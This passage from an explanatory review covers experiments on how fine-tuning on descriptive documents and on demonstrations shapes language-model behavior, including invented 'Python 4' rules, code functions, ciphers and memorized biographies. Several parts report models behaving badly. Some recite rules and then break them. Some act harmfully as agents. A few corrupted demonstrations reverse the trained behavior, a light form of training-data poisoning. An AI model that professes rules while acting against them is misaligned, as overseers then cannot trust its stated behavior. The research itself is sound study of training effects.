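| Gemma 3 27B | 190 million | 75% | 43% | 12% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | 190 million | 90% | 37% | 5% |

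In all but the smallest model, the documents largely determined what the model learned from identical demonstrations. This effect is far larger than any in the 2023 experiments, which also used less text. It required many documents. With only one million tokens (words or parts of words), the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model followed the Charter no more than its control did.

Most of these figures come from a single training run. The controls for the 27-billion-parameter model followed the Charter between 26% and 43% of the time, with no consistent trend as the amount of unrelated text changed. Gaps of 10 or 15 points could therefore be noise, but the 53-point gap for GLM-4.5-Air is surely real.

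The effect was easy to disrupt. Baines and colleagues changed 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations (2%) to favor one rule over the other. The GLM model trained on Charter documents followed the Charter only 13% of the time when the changed demonstrations favored Coin, down from 90%. The model trained on Coin documents chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time when they favored the Charter, down from 92%. Baines and colleagues describe both results as reversals, but the second model still picked the cheapest crew slightly more often than the Charter's choice (38%). The control model with the same Charter-favoring demonstrations followed the Charter 77% of the time, so the Coin documents still had a considerable effect.

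When asked about the Charter, the model with 2% Coin demonstrations recalled its clauses about as accurately as the model without the demonstrations, and was about as likely to favor rules over profit. It also listed the clauses when asked how it would choose a crew, but it didn't follow them when it did the job. An evaluation that only asked about the rules would have missed the difference between the two models.

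Something similar happened when Baines and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task. Without written reasoning, a Gemma 4 model trained on Charter documents followed the Charter only 8 points more often than its control. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted phrases from the Charter documents and then chose the cheaper crew. It isn't clear whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

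Results elsewhere are mixed. According to Baines and colleagues, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that documents about its constitution improved Claude's behavior in situations outside the fine-tuning data, and that the improvement could survive reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when a model was trained to reason.

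### Demonstrations hidden in the documents

About half of the documents in each set contain worked examples. One Charter memo compares four crews whose records differ only in deferrals (voyages put off that quarter) and registry rank, and awards the voyage to the crew with the most deferrals. This counts as a demonstration in this report, even though it looks like an office memo rather than a conversation. We therefore can't tell from the table above what descriptions do by themselves.

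Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model without the worked examples, keeping the total amount of text the same. The share of Charter choices was 65% with worked examples, 37% without them, and 22% for the control. Descriptions alone produced about a third of the gain, and even this may overstate their effect, because a sample document from the set without worked examples still mentions a crew with three deferrals that should come before a crew with one.

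Removing the worked examples from the Coin documents made little difference. After training on these documents, the model chose the cheapest crew 81% of the time with the examples and 79% without, compared with 69% for the control. Examples may matter more for the Charter because it has a sequence of conditions and tie-breaks to work out, while "choose the lowest price" is one familiar step.

In the full results, before the model saw any of the 8,192 demonstrations, it followed the Charter 38% of the time whether or not it had trained on worked examples. After the demonstrations, the model that had trained on worked examples followed it 65% of the time, and the other model 37%. So the worked examples apparently changed what the model learned from the later demonstrations rather than directly teaching it to follow the Charter, perhaps because the demonstrations looked like more cases of the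 same thing.

Another experiment tested held-out rules more directly. The documents covered all seven of the Charter's clauses for choosing a crew, but the demonstrations depended on only five. The other two, the weekly limit and the tie-break on deferrals, were held out. This time the demonstrations clearly favored the Charter, and every model learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without the documents. On the two held-out clauses, the Charter documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 19% to 53% and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 26% to 37%.

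When the team replaced the worked examples of those two clauses with more description, the gain shrank "by a factor of 0.73" for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma. This could mean that GLM's gain fell by 73%, leaving about 9 of its 34 points, or that it fell to 73%, leaving about 25. On either reading, descriptions helped with a rule that had no worked examples, but much less than the demonstrations helped with the other five.

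### What demonstrations add to the documents

If descriptions changed behavior by themselves, their effect should be about the same with and without demonstrations. Baines and colleagues propose a calculation that tests this, although they apply it to a different experiment. For any measured trait, it is

(documents and demonstrations) − (demonstrations only) − (documents only) + (neither)

The result is zero if the effects of documents and demonstrations add up, for example if each raises a trait by 10 points and together they raise it by 20. A positive result means each makes the other more effective.

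In the full results for GLM-4.5-Air, Charter documents raised the share of Charter choices by 17 points before the demonstrations (from 16% to 33%) and by 53 points after them (from 37% to 90%), a difference of 36 points. Part of that difference comes from format, because many of the early answers were unusable. But among usable answers, the demonstrations raised the share from 45% to about 91% for the model with Charter documents, while the control stayed at 37% or 38%. Learning to write a valid answer can't explain that rise. The demonstrations didn't favor the Charter over price, so they must have strengthened whichever rule the model already leaned towards. The model may have learned that its documents were a good guide to the answers, as in the link account, or it may just have become better at applying them.

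The experiment that Baines and colleagues used for their own calculation gave much less consistent results. It repeated part of the work of Li and colleagues, who introduced a method called *Model Spec Midtraining* earlier in 2026. Documents linked a liking for cream cheese to either affordability or America, and the demonstrations showed an assistant that preferred cream cheese. The experiment tested whether the model would come to favor affordable or American things in general. Across six models and twelve comparisons, the result was clearly positive in six comparisons, barely positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. In three of the models, the documents about America produced more pro-American answers without the cheese demonstrations than with them. The description-only account fits those cases well, since the documents had their effect without any demonstrations.

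A second replication measured how often models behaved harmfully when working as agents. Qwen2.5-32B did so 44% of the time after training on demonstrations of good behavior alone, and 6% of the time when it was trained on documents before the same demonstrations. For its successor, Qwen3-32B, the rates were 14% and 11%, because the demonstrations alone produced most of the reduction. When 2% of the demonstrations for Qwen2.5 showed bad behavior, the rates rose to 65% without documents and 31% with them. When 20% did, the rate with documents was 67%, the same as before any of this training.

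The hardest results to explain come from an invented programming language, "Python 4". Its documents covered eight main rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons and writing AND in capitals. Baines and colleagues then demonstrated four of the rules in solutions to programming problems, and measured how often the models used each rule in new problems that called for it:

| Model | Four demonstrated rules, before and after 1,024 examples | Other four rules, no examples | Other four rules, 256 examples | Other four rules, 1,024 examples |
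|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 16% → 83% | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39% → 88% | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (110B) | 76% → 91% | 75% | 68% | 50% |

Models that weren't trained on the documents almost never used the other four rules. The models that were trained on them evidently learned these rules before any fine-tuning on Python 4, though the documents also contain code that follows the rules. Demonstrations of different rules then made the models use these four less, the opposite of what happened with the chatbots.

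The decline was uneven. The smallest model's use of a built-in operator for multiplying matrices fell from 94% to 2%, while the 31-billion-parameter model used capitalized AND more often after 256 examples than before. Baines and colleagues call the overall decline surprising and don't settle on a cause, though ordinary forgetting is one candidate.

The choice of examples may also have contributed to the decline. Pangolin and Oryx are separate chatbots, so Oryx's replies don't show how Pangolin behaves. The eight Python rules, however, all belong to one language, and the team used only training solutions in which none of the other four appeared. A thousand programs that never use the matrix operator are some evidence that Python 4 programmers don't use it, despite the documents. Fine-tuning the same models on a thousand unrelated conversations would show how much of the decline is due to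 forgetting.

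## Whether a model can carry out a procedure it has only read

Pangolin's description only had to select a behavior GPT-3 could already produce. A new rule with several steps is a harder test. If those steps appear only in the rule's description, a model that reliably gets the right answer on new inputs must have used that description.

Short computer programs suit this test. A program defines a rule exactly, anyone can run it to check an answer, and a generator can produce hundreds that no model has seen. Cook and colleagues used such programs to study what they call *programming by backprop*. Backprop is short for backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how training should change a network's parameters. In the first version of their paper, from June 2025, they mainly tested small Llama 3 models. The current version, from February 2026, focuses on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion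 parameters and adds more GPT-4o experiments. It appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, with a new subtitle in which Cook and colleagues claim that an instruction is worth 100 examples. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication yet.

### Two losses and two training orders

Consider two invented functions:

```
def tavo(x):
    a = x + 3
    return 2 * a

def brimp(x):
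    a = x - 10
    b = abs(a)
    return 3 * b
```

For an input of 4, the function tavo adds 3 and doubles the result to get 14. The function brimp subtracts 10 to get −6, takes the absolute value, 6, and triples it to get 18. Here tavo is the auxiliary rule and brimp is the held-out rule. Each function's source code is its description, and a correct answer for a particular input is a demonstration.

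Training uses a separate loss for each kind of text:

L_text = −ln P(source code | a request for the function)

L_run = −ln P(answer | a question with the function's name and an input)

The request might be "Write a Python function that applies brimp to a number", and the question might be "What is brimp of 4?" The answer can include the working or be just the number. Training directly lowers both losses for tavo but only L_text for brimp. The test is whether L_run for brimp also falls, which would show that a model that has learned to write brimp's code can also compute its answers.

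Cook and colleagues compared two orders of training, each followed by a test on brimp. In the order they call *proactive*, the model trains first on tavo's code together with answers, such as 14 for an input of 4, and then on brimp's code without answers. In the order they call *retroactive*, it trains first on the code of both functions and then practices working out answers for tavo.

Practicing on tavo before reading brimp could change how much the model learns from brimp's code, as in implicit meta-learning. Practicing afterward can help only by changing what the model does with code it has already stored, and it may cause the model to forget some of that code.

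### Results on random arithmetic

The main experiment used 100 auxiliary functions and 100 held-out ones. A generator built them from arithmetic operations, absolute values, comparisons, loops and if-statements, and the inputs were whole numbers between −50 and 49. Each auxiliary function came with 30 worked executions. Training went through the data for each stage five times. These were the results for the held-out functions in the first order:

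| Training | Accuracy on held-out functions |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| First stage only (code and executions of auxiliary functions) | Negligible to low |
| Second stage only (code of held-out functions) | Negligible to low |
| Both stages | 37% for Qwen3-14B |

The first-stage result rules out some uninteresting explanations, such as a model scoring well just by learning which answers are common. If many of the functions returned zero, for example, a model could do well on brimp that way without having read its code. In the first stage, the models had not read brimp's code and did not do well on it.

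The second-stage result counts against the description-only account. These models had read the code of the functions they were tested on and had already been trained to answer questions, yet they could hardly use the code. Success here requires more than the small shifts in probability seen with teachers and medical advice, because the description has to make the model answer with one exact number.

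In the June 2025 version, Cook and colleagues mixed 1,000 ordinary mathematics examples into the second stage to preserve the models' ability to follow instructions, and found this crucial to success. Training only on requests for code can evidently damage a model's ability to answer other questions. Some of the failure after reading alone could therefore come from this damage, which practice prevents or repairs, rather than from an inability to connect code to answers.

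A model that scores 37% may also be quite good at individual steps. Suppose a function has five steps and an error in any of them makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 82% of the time will then get about 37% of the answers right (0.82⁵ ≈ 0.37). The functions varied in length, so this only illustrates the difference between a model that can't use the description and one that uses it unreliably. Putting the code in the prompt gave higher accuracy, as it did with the chatbots.

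### Working shown and working hidden

Models did better when they wrote out the intermediate steps than when they answered immediately. Cook and colleagues made the worked demonstrations by giving GPT-4o the algorithm and the correct answer and asking it for the reasoning. A demonstration for tavo might include the steps "4 plus 3 is 7" and "twice 7 is 14".

This resembles the thinking line in the chatbot demonstrations. A model that imitates it can recall brimp one line at a time and do an easy calculation after each line, so it never has to hold the whole procedure in its internal activity. This ability is useful, but it is mostly reciting a description and then following the recited text, which Evans's definition of out-of-context reasoning excludes.

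The immediate answers are more informative. Larger models sometimes got them right, though less often, so some could apparently carry out several steps without writing anything down. This is more than the chatbot results showed, since even the rule for opposites needed only one fact from the model's earlier training.

Cook and colleagues also tested the models on combinations of two functions that had appeared separately in training. For example, applying tavo to 4 gives 14, and applying brimp to 14 gives 12. The models solved some of these with written reasoning. Without it, the smaller models failed and GPT-4o solved some. Written reasoning splits the task into two ordinary questions, so success there adds little to the main result. GPT-4o's immediate answers are harder to explain unless the model has an internal form of each function that it can combine with another.

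*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) provides some related evidence that such forms exist. Its experiments indicate that coding models represent what a program computes, its programming language and its strategy as separate components that they can recombine. Fine-tuning on invented algorithms written only in Python also carried over to other programming languages. To run brimp from memory, a model would need a representation of what brimp does that is separate from the wording of its code. But rewriting an algorithm in another language is a different task from calculating its result, and a model could be good at only one of them.

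### More functions and more examples

Cook and colleagues trained three Llama models on varying numbers of auxiliary functions, up to 800, and tested them on 200 held-out functions. Accuracy generally rose with the number of auxiliary functions. Larger models needed fewer of them, and the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well after training on 100 as the 1-billion-parameter model did after 800.

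This improvement fits the incentive argument for the link account. The format account explains it less well, because a model should not need hundreds of different functions to learn that a question about one of them should be answered with a number. Still, more functions also give the model more practice at arithmetic and at writing out steps, so the improvement could come from better calculation.

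In a second experiment, on the Llama model with 3 billion parameters, giving each auxiliary function more examples also improved accuracy on the held-out functions. This is a little surprising, because in the alias experiments definitions stopped mattering when a model could learn everything from the questions. Definitions of arithmetic functions probably stay useful for longer. Working out brimp from the answers 18 for an input of 4, 12 for 14 and 0 for 10 takes some effort, while the code gives the procedure directly.

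The small models in these experiments are several generations old. The published confidence intervals also understate the uncertainty, because they reflect only the 16 sampled answers to each problem. In the June 2025 version, Cook and colleagues trained with only one random seed because of limited computing power, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

### One instruction against 100 examples

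If a model can learn a procedure from its code, the developer may not need to collect examples of it. Cook and colleagues tested this on models that had completed the first stage of proactive training. They trained one model on the code for a new arithmetic function, and others on different numbers of executions of that function without the code. Training on a single piece of code worked as well as, or better than, training on up to 100 executions, whether the executions showed their working or gave only inputs and outputs.

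The comparison with worked examples is more surprising, because a careful person would often need far fewer than 100 of them to work out the function. For a function as simple as brimp, a single worked answer shows nearly the whole procedure (subtract 10, drop the minus sign, triple the result). Functions with loops and if-statements need more examples, because one input may not trigger every branch. Code therefore probably has an advantage beyond containing more information. The model seems to learn inefficiently from the examples, perhaps because it has to separate the general steps from the particular numbers.

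The model reads the code that counts as "one instruction" five times, because training makes five passes through the data, and it sees each example five times too. The first stage also requires 3,000 executions, 30 for each of 100 functions. If every later function saves about 100 examples, a developer has to teach about 30 functions before the method saves anything overall.

Even that estimate is uncertain, because both methods began with the same first stage. This makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how many examples an unprepared model would need. If preparation also speeds up learning from examples, an unprepared model would need more than 100, and the first stage would become worthwhile sooner.

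A developer might instead try to teach a procedure through examples that someone else wrote with its help. *From Execution to Capability* (2026) tested this with a 9-billion-parameter model on scientific problems divided into sub-steps. One version trained on solutions that a stronger model wrote with guidance from procedures, and another trained on solutions that the same stronger model wrote without it. Neither version had access to the procedures during the test.

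The model with procedure-guided training solved 10.0% of held-out problems, compared with 6.7% for the model trained on ordinary solutions and 3.3% before training. Those percentages are consistent with three, two and one solved out of 30. The scores on sub-steps were 27.9%, 26.4% and 29.3% respectively, so both kinds of training slightly lowered them. The smaller model was never trained on the text of a procedure, so this experiment doesn't test programming by backprop. It does suggest that good examples of some procedures won't necessarily teach a model to handle new problems, even when the examples are based on a written procedure.

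### Why reading first is harder

The order of the two training stages mattered a lot when both used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. In their June 2025 version, Cook and colleagues found that training mostly failed if the model read all the functions before practicing on some of them. The current version specifies that the model at first memorizes the executions it practices on, and needs many more of them before its accuracy on held-out functions improves.

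Cook and colleagues suggest that practicing first helps because training on code does little for a model's ability to run it until the model has learned how code relates to answers. To support this, they trained the Llama model with 8 billion parameters on all the random arithmetic data in a single stage. This worked less well than practicing first, but it nearly caught up when they repeated the code of the held-out functions often enough, with different requests in front of it. In a mixed dataset, some of those repetitions come after the model has begun to learn the connection, when they can improve its ability to run the code.

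That explanation is reasonable, though repetition could also help by making the model remember the code better. Forgetting may also contribute to the advantage of practicing first, because when practice comes second, the model sees thousands of executions of other functions between reading the held-out functions' code and being tested on it. Asking the model to write out brimp's code at the end of each training procedure would show how much of the difference comes from forgetting.

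The mixed experiment is closest to the original chatbot design, which also had a single stage. It suggests that the chatbot experiment may have underestimated what demonstrations can do, since GPT-3 read many descriptions before it had seen enough demonstrations to benefit from the descriptions.

### Reinforcement learning after reading

Reinforcement learning made reading first much more effective. The model made eight attempts at each question about an auxiliary function instead of copying given solutions. Each attempt earned +1 for a correct final answer in the required format, 0 for a wrong one in that format, and −1 if it gave no answer in that format.

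The method compares each attempt's reward with the average of its group. If two of the eight attempts are correct and the other six are wrong but well formatted, the average is 0.25. The correct attempts are then 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training rescales these differences and uses them to make the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts earn 0, there is no difference to learn from.

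The model has to get some answers right by itself before training can make it more accurate. After reading tavo's code, it might occasionally recall the steps correctly, and the reward would then reinforce whatever it did. Berglund and colleagues saw something similar when a description made a model reply in German just often enough for a reward to reinforce the behavior.

This gives the link account a plausible advantage. Supervised training supplies the right answer for tavo, so the model can learn that answer without using tavo's code. In reinforcement learning the model has to find the answer, and recalling the code is probably the easiest way. The habit of recalling code has a good chance of carrying over to brimp.

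However, the rewards also train the format directly. If four attempts have the required format but are wrong, and the other four lack the format, the average reward is −0.5. Training then favors the well-formatted attempts, although none of the eight contained a correct answer. Some early improvement under reinforcement learning could come from this alone. A graph of how often the models used the right format, next to the graph of accuracy, would let readers distinguish better formatting from better answers.

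Cook and colleagues also tried an intermediate method, *direct preference optimization*, on the Llama model with 8 billion parameters. This method trains a model on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. It did considerably better than supervised training, and reinforcement learning did better still. Learning what to avoid therefore seems to help, and learning from the model's own current attempts may help further, though Cook and colleagues are rightly tentative about the second point.

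Supervised training after reading can work. It worked to some extent in their experiment on grammars, and in the trading-crew experiments by Baines and colleagues, training on documents and then on demonstrations had large effects, though mostly with demonstrations that fitted the documented rule.

### Code, English and invented grammars

Most descriptions of how an assistant should behave are in English, so it matters whether these results depend on code. Cook and colleagues tested this by replacing the source code with English descriptions with the same meaning. One function in their data, Blaankle, adds a number to itself and takes the absolute value. Its English description is of a process that doubles an input value and returns the absolute value of the result.

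The models learned more from code than from English. The June 2025 version reports a large difference that surprised the researchers, and the current version adds that the difference is smaller for larger models. One possible reason is that English can be ambiguous about the order of steps, especially for functions with several branches. Another is that the models' main training included a lot of code, often near examples of its output, so they may already have some practice at connecting the two. Clearer English would help if ambiguity is the problem, but not if the advantage comes from that earlier training.

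The experiments also narrow down which kind of paraphrase augmentation a model needs. Berglund and colleagues had reworded the rules themselves, whereas Cook and colleagues left the code unchanged and used 20 templates to vary the request that came before it. They found this variation essential. A model that has only produced brimp's code after one exact request may be unable to recall it when asked about brimp of 4.

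Programming by backprop is not limited to programs. In another experiment, the descriptions were *context-free grammars*, which are sets of replacement rules for building sentences. A tiny one might have these rules:

- a sentence is a GROUP followed by "wug";
- a GROUP is either "dax" or "dax" followed by another GROUP.

One grammar, for example, allows "dax wug" and "dax dax wug" but not "wug dax". The models first trained on some grammars with example sentences, then on other grammars with only the rules. When asked for a sentence from a grammar in the second group, they followed its rules far more often than random strings of its words would. After either stage alone, they did about as well as random strings. Training on the rules of all the grammars first and then on example sentences also worked, but less well.

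The models wrote these sentences without reasoning beforehand, which makes this a clearer case of out-of-context reasoning than worked arithmetic. The task is still easier than it may look, because each word the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so the unfinished sentence records what the model has done so far. A model could also pass by finding one short valid sentence for each grammar, without being able to use the rest of the rules.

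Cook and colleagues take the grammar results to mean that symbolic structure matters more than code as such. That seems right, but it leaves open whether a model could learn an equally complicated procedure from an ordinary office memo. The Charter for trading crews was closer to such a memo, and performance improved much less on its clauses without demonstrations than on those with them.

### Ciphers with lopsided examples

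A description can also cover cases that demonstrations leave out. Cook and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o with variations of well-known ciphers, such as the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet. In their variation of the Caesar cipher, called Alice, the shift grows with a letter's position in the text. Counting positions from zero, a starting shift of 3 turns "aaa" into "def".

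A shift of 13 is by far the most common in examples of shift ciphers on the web. The researchers built a similar imbalance into a set of demonstrations, and a model trained on them did well on the common shifts and worse on others. Another model was first trained to run solutions to ordinary programming puzzles, then trained on the code of the new ciphers without any examples of encryption. Its accuracy was more even across shifts. The best results came from combining the cipher code with the imbalanced demonstrations.

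The demonstrations here are incomplete but correct, so they never conflict with the code. This is a much easier test for descriptions than the trading-crew experiments with contradictory demonstrations.

The held-out ciphers also matter because they were very different from the auxiliary rules, which were puzzles that gave GPT-4o no practice at encryption.

Cook and colleagues see this as a general ability to run programs from memory, which fits the link account. But GPT-4o probably didn't need the puzzle code in its fine-tuning data much, because it had already learned many such puzzles. The incentive argument for the link account implies that practice on familiar puzzles should do little to teach a model to use new descriptions. If it worked anyway, perhaps GPT-4o could already use stored code and the puzzles mostly accustomed it to the task. Testing GPT-4o on the ciphers after practice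 on puzzles whose code it had not just been trained on would help settle this.

### Familiar puzzles

The puzzles came from LeetCode, a website where programmers practice for job interviews. Cook and colleagues used 702 of them, each with a solution in Python and a set of questions about particular inputs. They also used this material for both training orders and held out some of the puzzles. The models could often solve these puzzles before any fine-tuning, unlike the random functions.

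Models were most accurate when they practiced first and then read the held-out solutions, so the descriptions helped even here. In the opposite order, the descriptions added almost nothing. A model that read all the solutions and then practiced on some of the puzzles did about as well on the held-out puzzles as a model that did the same practice without reading any solutions.

This is consistent with the format account. The model had already learned most of these algorithms, and practice with other puzzles was enough to get it to use them. A researcher who ran only the full procedure would have seen accuracy on held-out puzzles rise and might have attributed the gain to a new connection between code and behavior. The same mistake could easily happen with a chatbot rule that a model has already partly learned, such as answering in German.

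The result doesn't show that practice taught only the format, though. The model's main training presumably included solutions to many of these puzzles, and practice may have made the model better at using those stored solutions, in which case reading them again would add little. Practice could also have improved the model's calculations. For unfamiliar functions, at least, practice alone can't be enough, because a model that has never read brimp's code has no information about what brimp does.

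### The control that would separate the accounts

The experiments on random functions show that both reading and practice are necessary for good accuracy, but not what practice contributes. It might teach the model that a function's code predicts its answers, which is the link account. It might also teach the model to respond to a question with a calculation, or make its calculations more accurate.

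A shuffled version of the first stage would help a great deal. The model would still read tavo's code, but every answer about tavo would come from some other function, such as one that subtracts 1 then triples the result. For an input of 4, the answer would be 9 instead of 14. This would remove only the match between each function's code and its answers, leaving the programs, the kinds of question and the amount of correct arithmetic the same. In the second stage, the model would read brimp's true code as before.

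If accuracy on brimp stayed near 37%, the match would be unnecessary, and practice would have to help through format or better calculation. If accuracy fell to almost nothing, that would strongly support the link account. The paper's appendices don't include this control. One appendix tests practice alone, but without any descriptions of the held-out functions, so the model should fail under every account.

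Shuffling works better with programs than with chatbots, because with 100 functions there is no single wrong answer, like Oryx's Italian, that could spread to the held-out rules. The model might still learn to distrust code, so a second control should omit the auxiliary functions' code but keep their correct answers. This would give the model the same practice at calculation without giving it a reason to trust or distrust code.

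To test how much of the gain comes from better calculation, the experimenter could put brimp's code in the prompt and measure the model's accuracy before and after it practices on other functions. If practice raised accuracy by 5 points with the code in the prompt and by 35 points without it, better calculation could explain only a small part of the 35-point gain.

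## Whether demonstrations change how descriptions are stored or how they are recalled

Demonstrations that come after a model has read a held-out description can improve only how it recalls and uses that description. If demonstrations help only when they come earlier or alongside, they may be changing how the model stores the description. But late demonstrations can also fail because the model has forgotten the description, so the results for programs don't settle the question.

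Studies of facts test this more cleanly, but answering a question about a fact is simpler than following a rule. The answer to "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" is a name that appeared in training, whereas to answer as Pangolin, the model has to recall that Pangolin answers in German and then write a German sentence about the weather that appears in no description.

### Biographies of invented people

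Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and generated a six-sentence biography of each, giving the person's date of birth, city of birth, university, subject, employer and employer's city, in that order. The researchers trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on all the biographies and on question-answer pairs about half of the people, then asked it about the other half. The biographies correspond to descriptions, and the question-answer pairs correspond to demonstrations.

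A model that trained on biographies together with questions about half the people got 86.6% of the answers about the other half right. A model that trained on the biographies first and the questions afterward got 9.7%. Even that score overstates how well the second model could recall the biographies. It got 33% of the dates of birth right, but the date of birth was the only fact that came straight after the name, and always answering New York for the employer's city would be right 13.7% of the time.

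The model had memorized the biographies almost perfectly, and after fine-tuning it could answer nearly every question it had practiced. A model five times as large did no better after 1,350 passes through the biographies. Fine-tuning with small adapters that left most of the original weights unchanged improved accuracy only slightly, so forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem either.

So far, this suggests that the questions work by changing storage, since the main difference was when the model saw them. But late questions worked well when the biographies were more varied:

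| Biographies of each person | Accuracy when questions came afterward |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, with facts in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same wording but facts in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded, with facts in different orders | 96.6% |

Late practice can therefore teach recall, provided the model has stored the facts in a suitable form. To identify that form, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes to predict each fact in a biography from the model's internal activity at several points in the text. When the model had been trained on only one biography per person, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time at earlier points and almost always right at the word just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on October 2, 1996, who studied communications at MIT, works at Meta", which doesn't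 help much when a question gives only the person's name.

After a model was trained on five varied biographies per person, probes could read all six facts from it almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them. In another test, the probes were given only the person's name, and their accuracy closely matched the model's accuracy after it was trained on questions. Varied descriptions evidently lead the model to link each fact to the name, and later questions can then teach it to retrieve the fact.

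Mixing the questions in with the biographies made such variation almost unnecessary. During mixed training, the model first learned answers about the people in the questions and then memorized their biographies. Later, it learned the other biographies and began answering questions about those people. The researchers compare this to a student who prepares from old exam papers. It is plausible that the model learned from the questions to attach facts to names and then stored the remaining biographies in the same way. However, the main probing experiments used models trained on biographies alone, so they are direct evidence about variation, not about mixed-in questions.

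Mixing isn't enough by itself, since the chatbot experiment also mixed its data and failed when each description had only one wording. One obvious difference is that the biography model was trained on demonstrations for 50,000 people, while the chatbot experiment used demonstrations for three chatbots.

How a model stores one description can also depend on the other descriptions it is trained on. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and trained the model on questions about only the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Probes indicated that the model now attached these people's facts more directly to their names. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead of the celebrities didn't have this effect. Rewording Oryx's description might therefore help the model store Pangolin's,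 and Pangolin's score would then rise even if the model had learned nothing about turning descriptions into behavior.

### Facts learned by rote

Facts that a model sees in only one wording can become usable later if that wording is simple enough. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, first released in July 2025, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) used pretrained models. They invented 100 facts for each of five relations, including mother, author and capital, and gave each relation its own meaningless token. If "zq" is the token for mother, the training text is just "Gene Finley zq Cody Ross".

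After 20 passes through these texts, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 36% of ordinary questions and prompts right, surprisingly high for a model that had never seen "zq" explained, though the scoring leniently accepted the right name anywhere in the next 50 tokens. The researchers then trained it for one pass on 50 facts from each relation, using one meaningful prompt such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Accuracy rose to 76% across ten new wordings, and to 91% if the training had used ten wordings instead of one. All eight models tested, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, improved substantially.

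The effect looks weaker when measured by probability. For facts left out of the second stage, the average probability of the right answer rose from 0.18 to 0.79 with the practiced wording, but only from 0 to 0.17 with new wordings. It didn't rise for unrelated questions, so the model wasn't just repeating the stored name whenever a question mentioned a familiar person.

The model needed very little practice. In one test, it memorized 100 facts about authors and then trained eight times on one question about one of those facts. It then answered questions with the same wording correctly for all the other facts, and reworded questions correctly 76% of the time. Accuracy depended heavily on how well the model had memorized the facts. With 50 practiced facts, accuracy on new wordings was 35% after three passes of memorization, 89% after six and 98% after twenty.

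These results support the view that demonstrations change how descriptions are recalled. The model had stored all the facts before it saw any meaningful questions, and a single question could hardly have changed how it stored the other 99 facts. It more likely learned to treat the question as equivalent to "zq".

*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) analyzes a much simpler model, but it helps explain why one question was enough. According to its theory, fine-tuning doesn't need to revisit every stored fact, but it does need to cover enough of the templates in which the model learned them. All the author facts shared one template, so one question covered it. The biographies used 291 sentence templates, which questions about 50,000 people should have covered easily, but late questions still failed when each person had one biography. The theory describes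 a model that has stored each answer with its subject and relation, and the probes found that the model had not done this in that case.

The rote texts avoided this problem because they had only "zq" between the name and the answer. Qwen's main training presumably also included varied texts about many people, which may have helped in the same way as the celebrity biographies.

In an additional test from the July 2025 version, Wu and colleagues taught the model more facts through the same token after it had practiced the questions, and it could answer questions about those facts too. A model can therefore learn how to retrieve facts before it learns the facts themselves, so if demonstrations work when they come before the descriptions, that isn't good evidence that they change storage. Success with later demonstrations is still good evidence that they change recall.

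Wu and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations of prompts containing "zq" with those of ordinary questions. On a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction, similarity to new wordings rose from 0.58 to 0.71 after practice, while similarity to unrelated prompts stayed at 0.50. This fits the idea that the questions gave "zq" a meaning. But similarity to the practiced question rose only from 0.87 to 0.90, even though the probability of a right answer more than quadrupled, so similarity can't fully explain the improvement.

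Later training can also teach a model to draw false conclusions from facts it has stored. After the model had memorized 100 facts about mothers, the researchers trained it on false claims that 50 of the mothers were abusing their children. The model then made the same claim about the other 50, while still answering the original questions correctly. Demonstrations that contradict Oryx's description could likewise teach a model the wrong link between the description and behavior.

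### Where a model stores a fact

In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) studied questions that require one more step. They fine-tuned the openly available model OLMo-7B on sentences like "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and tested whether it would give Japanese as the language of John Doe's city. This is closer to the Pangolin test, where the model has to get from a name to a language and then do something with that language that it already knew how to do.

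They distinguish three kinds of component inside the model:

- *Informative components* store the new fact as changes to their weights, such as the connection from John Doe to Tokyo.
- *Upstream components* turn the prompt into a query that reaches the stored fact, such as a representation of John Doe.
- *Downstream components* turn the result into an answer, such as Tokyo into Japanese.

Let R be the log-probability of the right answer in the original model. To see whether a component C is informative, the researchers ask what would happen if C alone had its new weights:

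informative score = R(with C's new weights only) − R

For the downstream score, C keeps its old weights but receives the input it would get if the earlier layers had their new weights:

downstream score = R(with C's output for that new input) − R

The upstream score measures how much more C's output matters when the later layers have their new weights. The team estimated all three scores with linear approximations to save time. In the John Doe task, the informative components were mostly in early and middle layers, where the model processes the name. The downstream components were in late layers, at the end of the prompt.

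To test this directly, the team prevented some layers from changing during fine-tuning. It also ran a second task, in which the model learned "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple. Here the model has to get to Tokyo before it can use the new fact. The score is the average rank of the right answer among 20 options, counting from zero, so guessing gives about 9.5:

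| Layers that couldn't change | Language of John Doe's city | Mayor of the temple's city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

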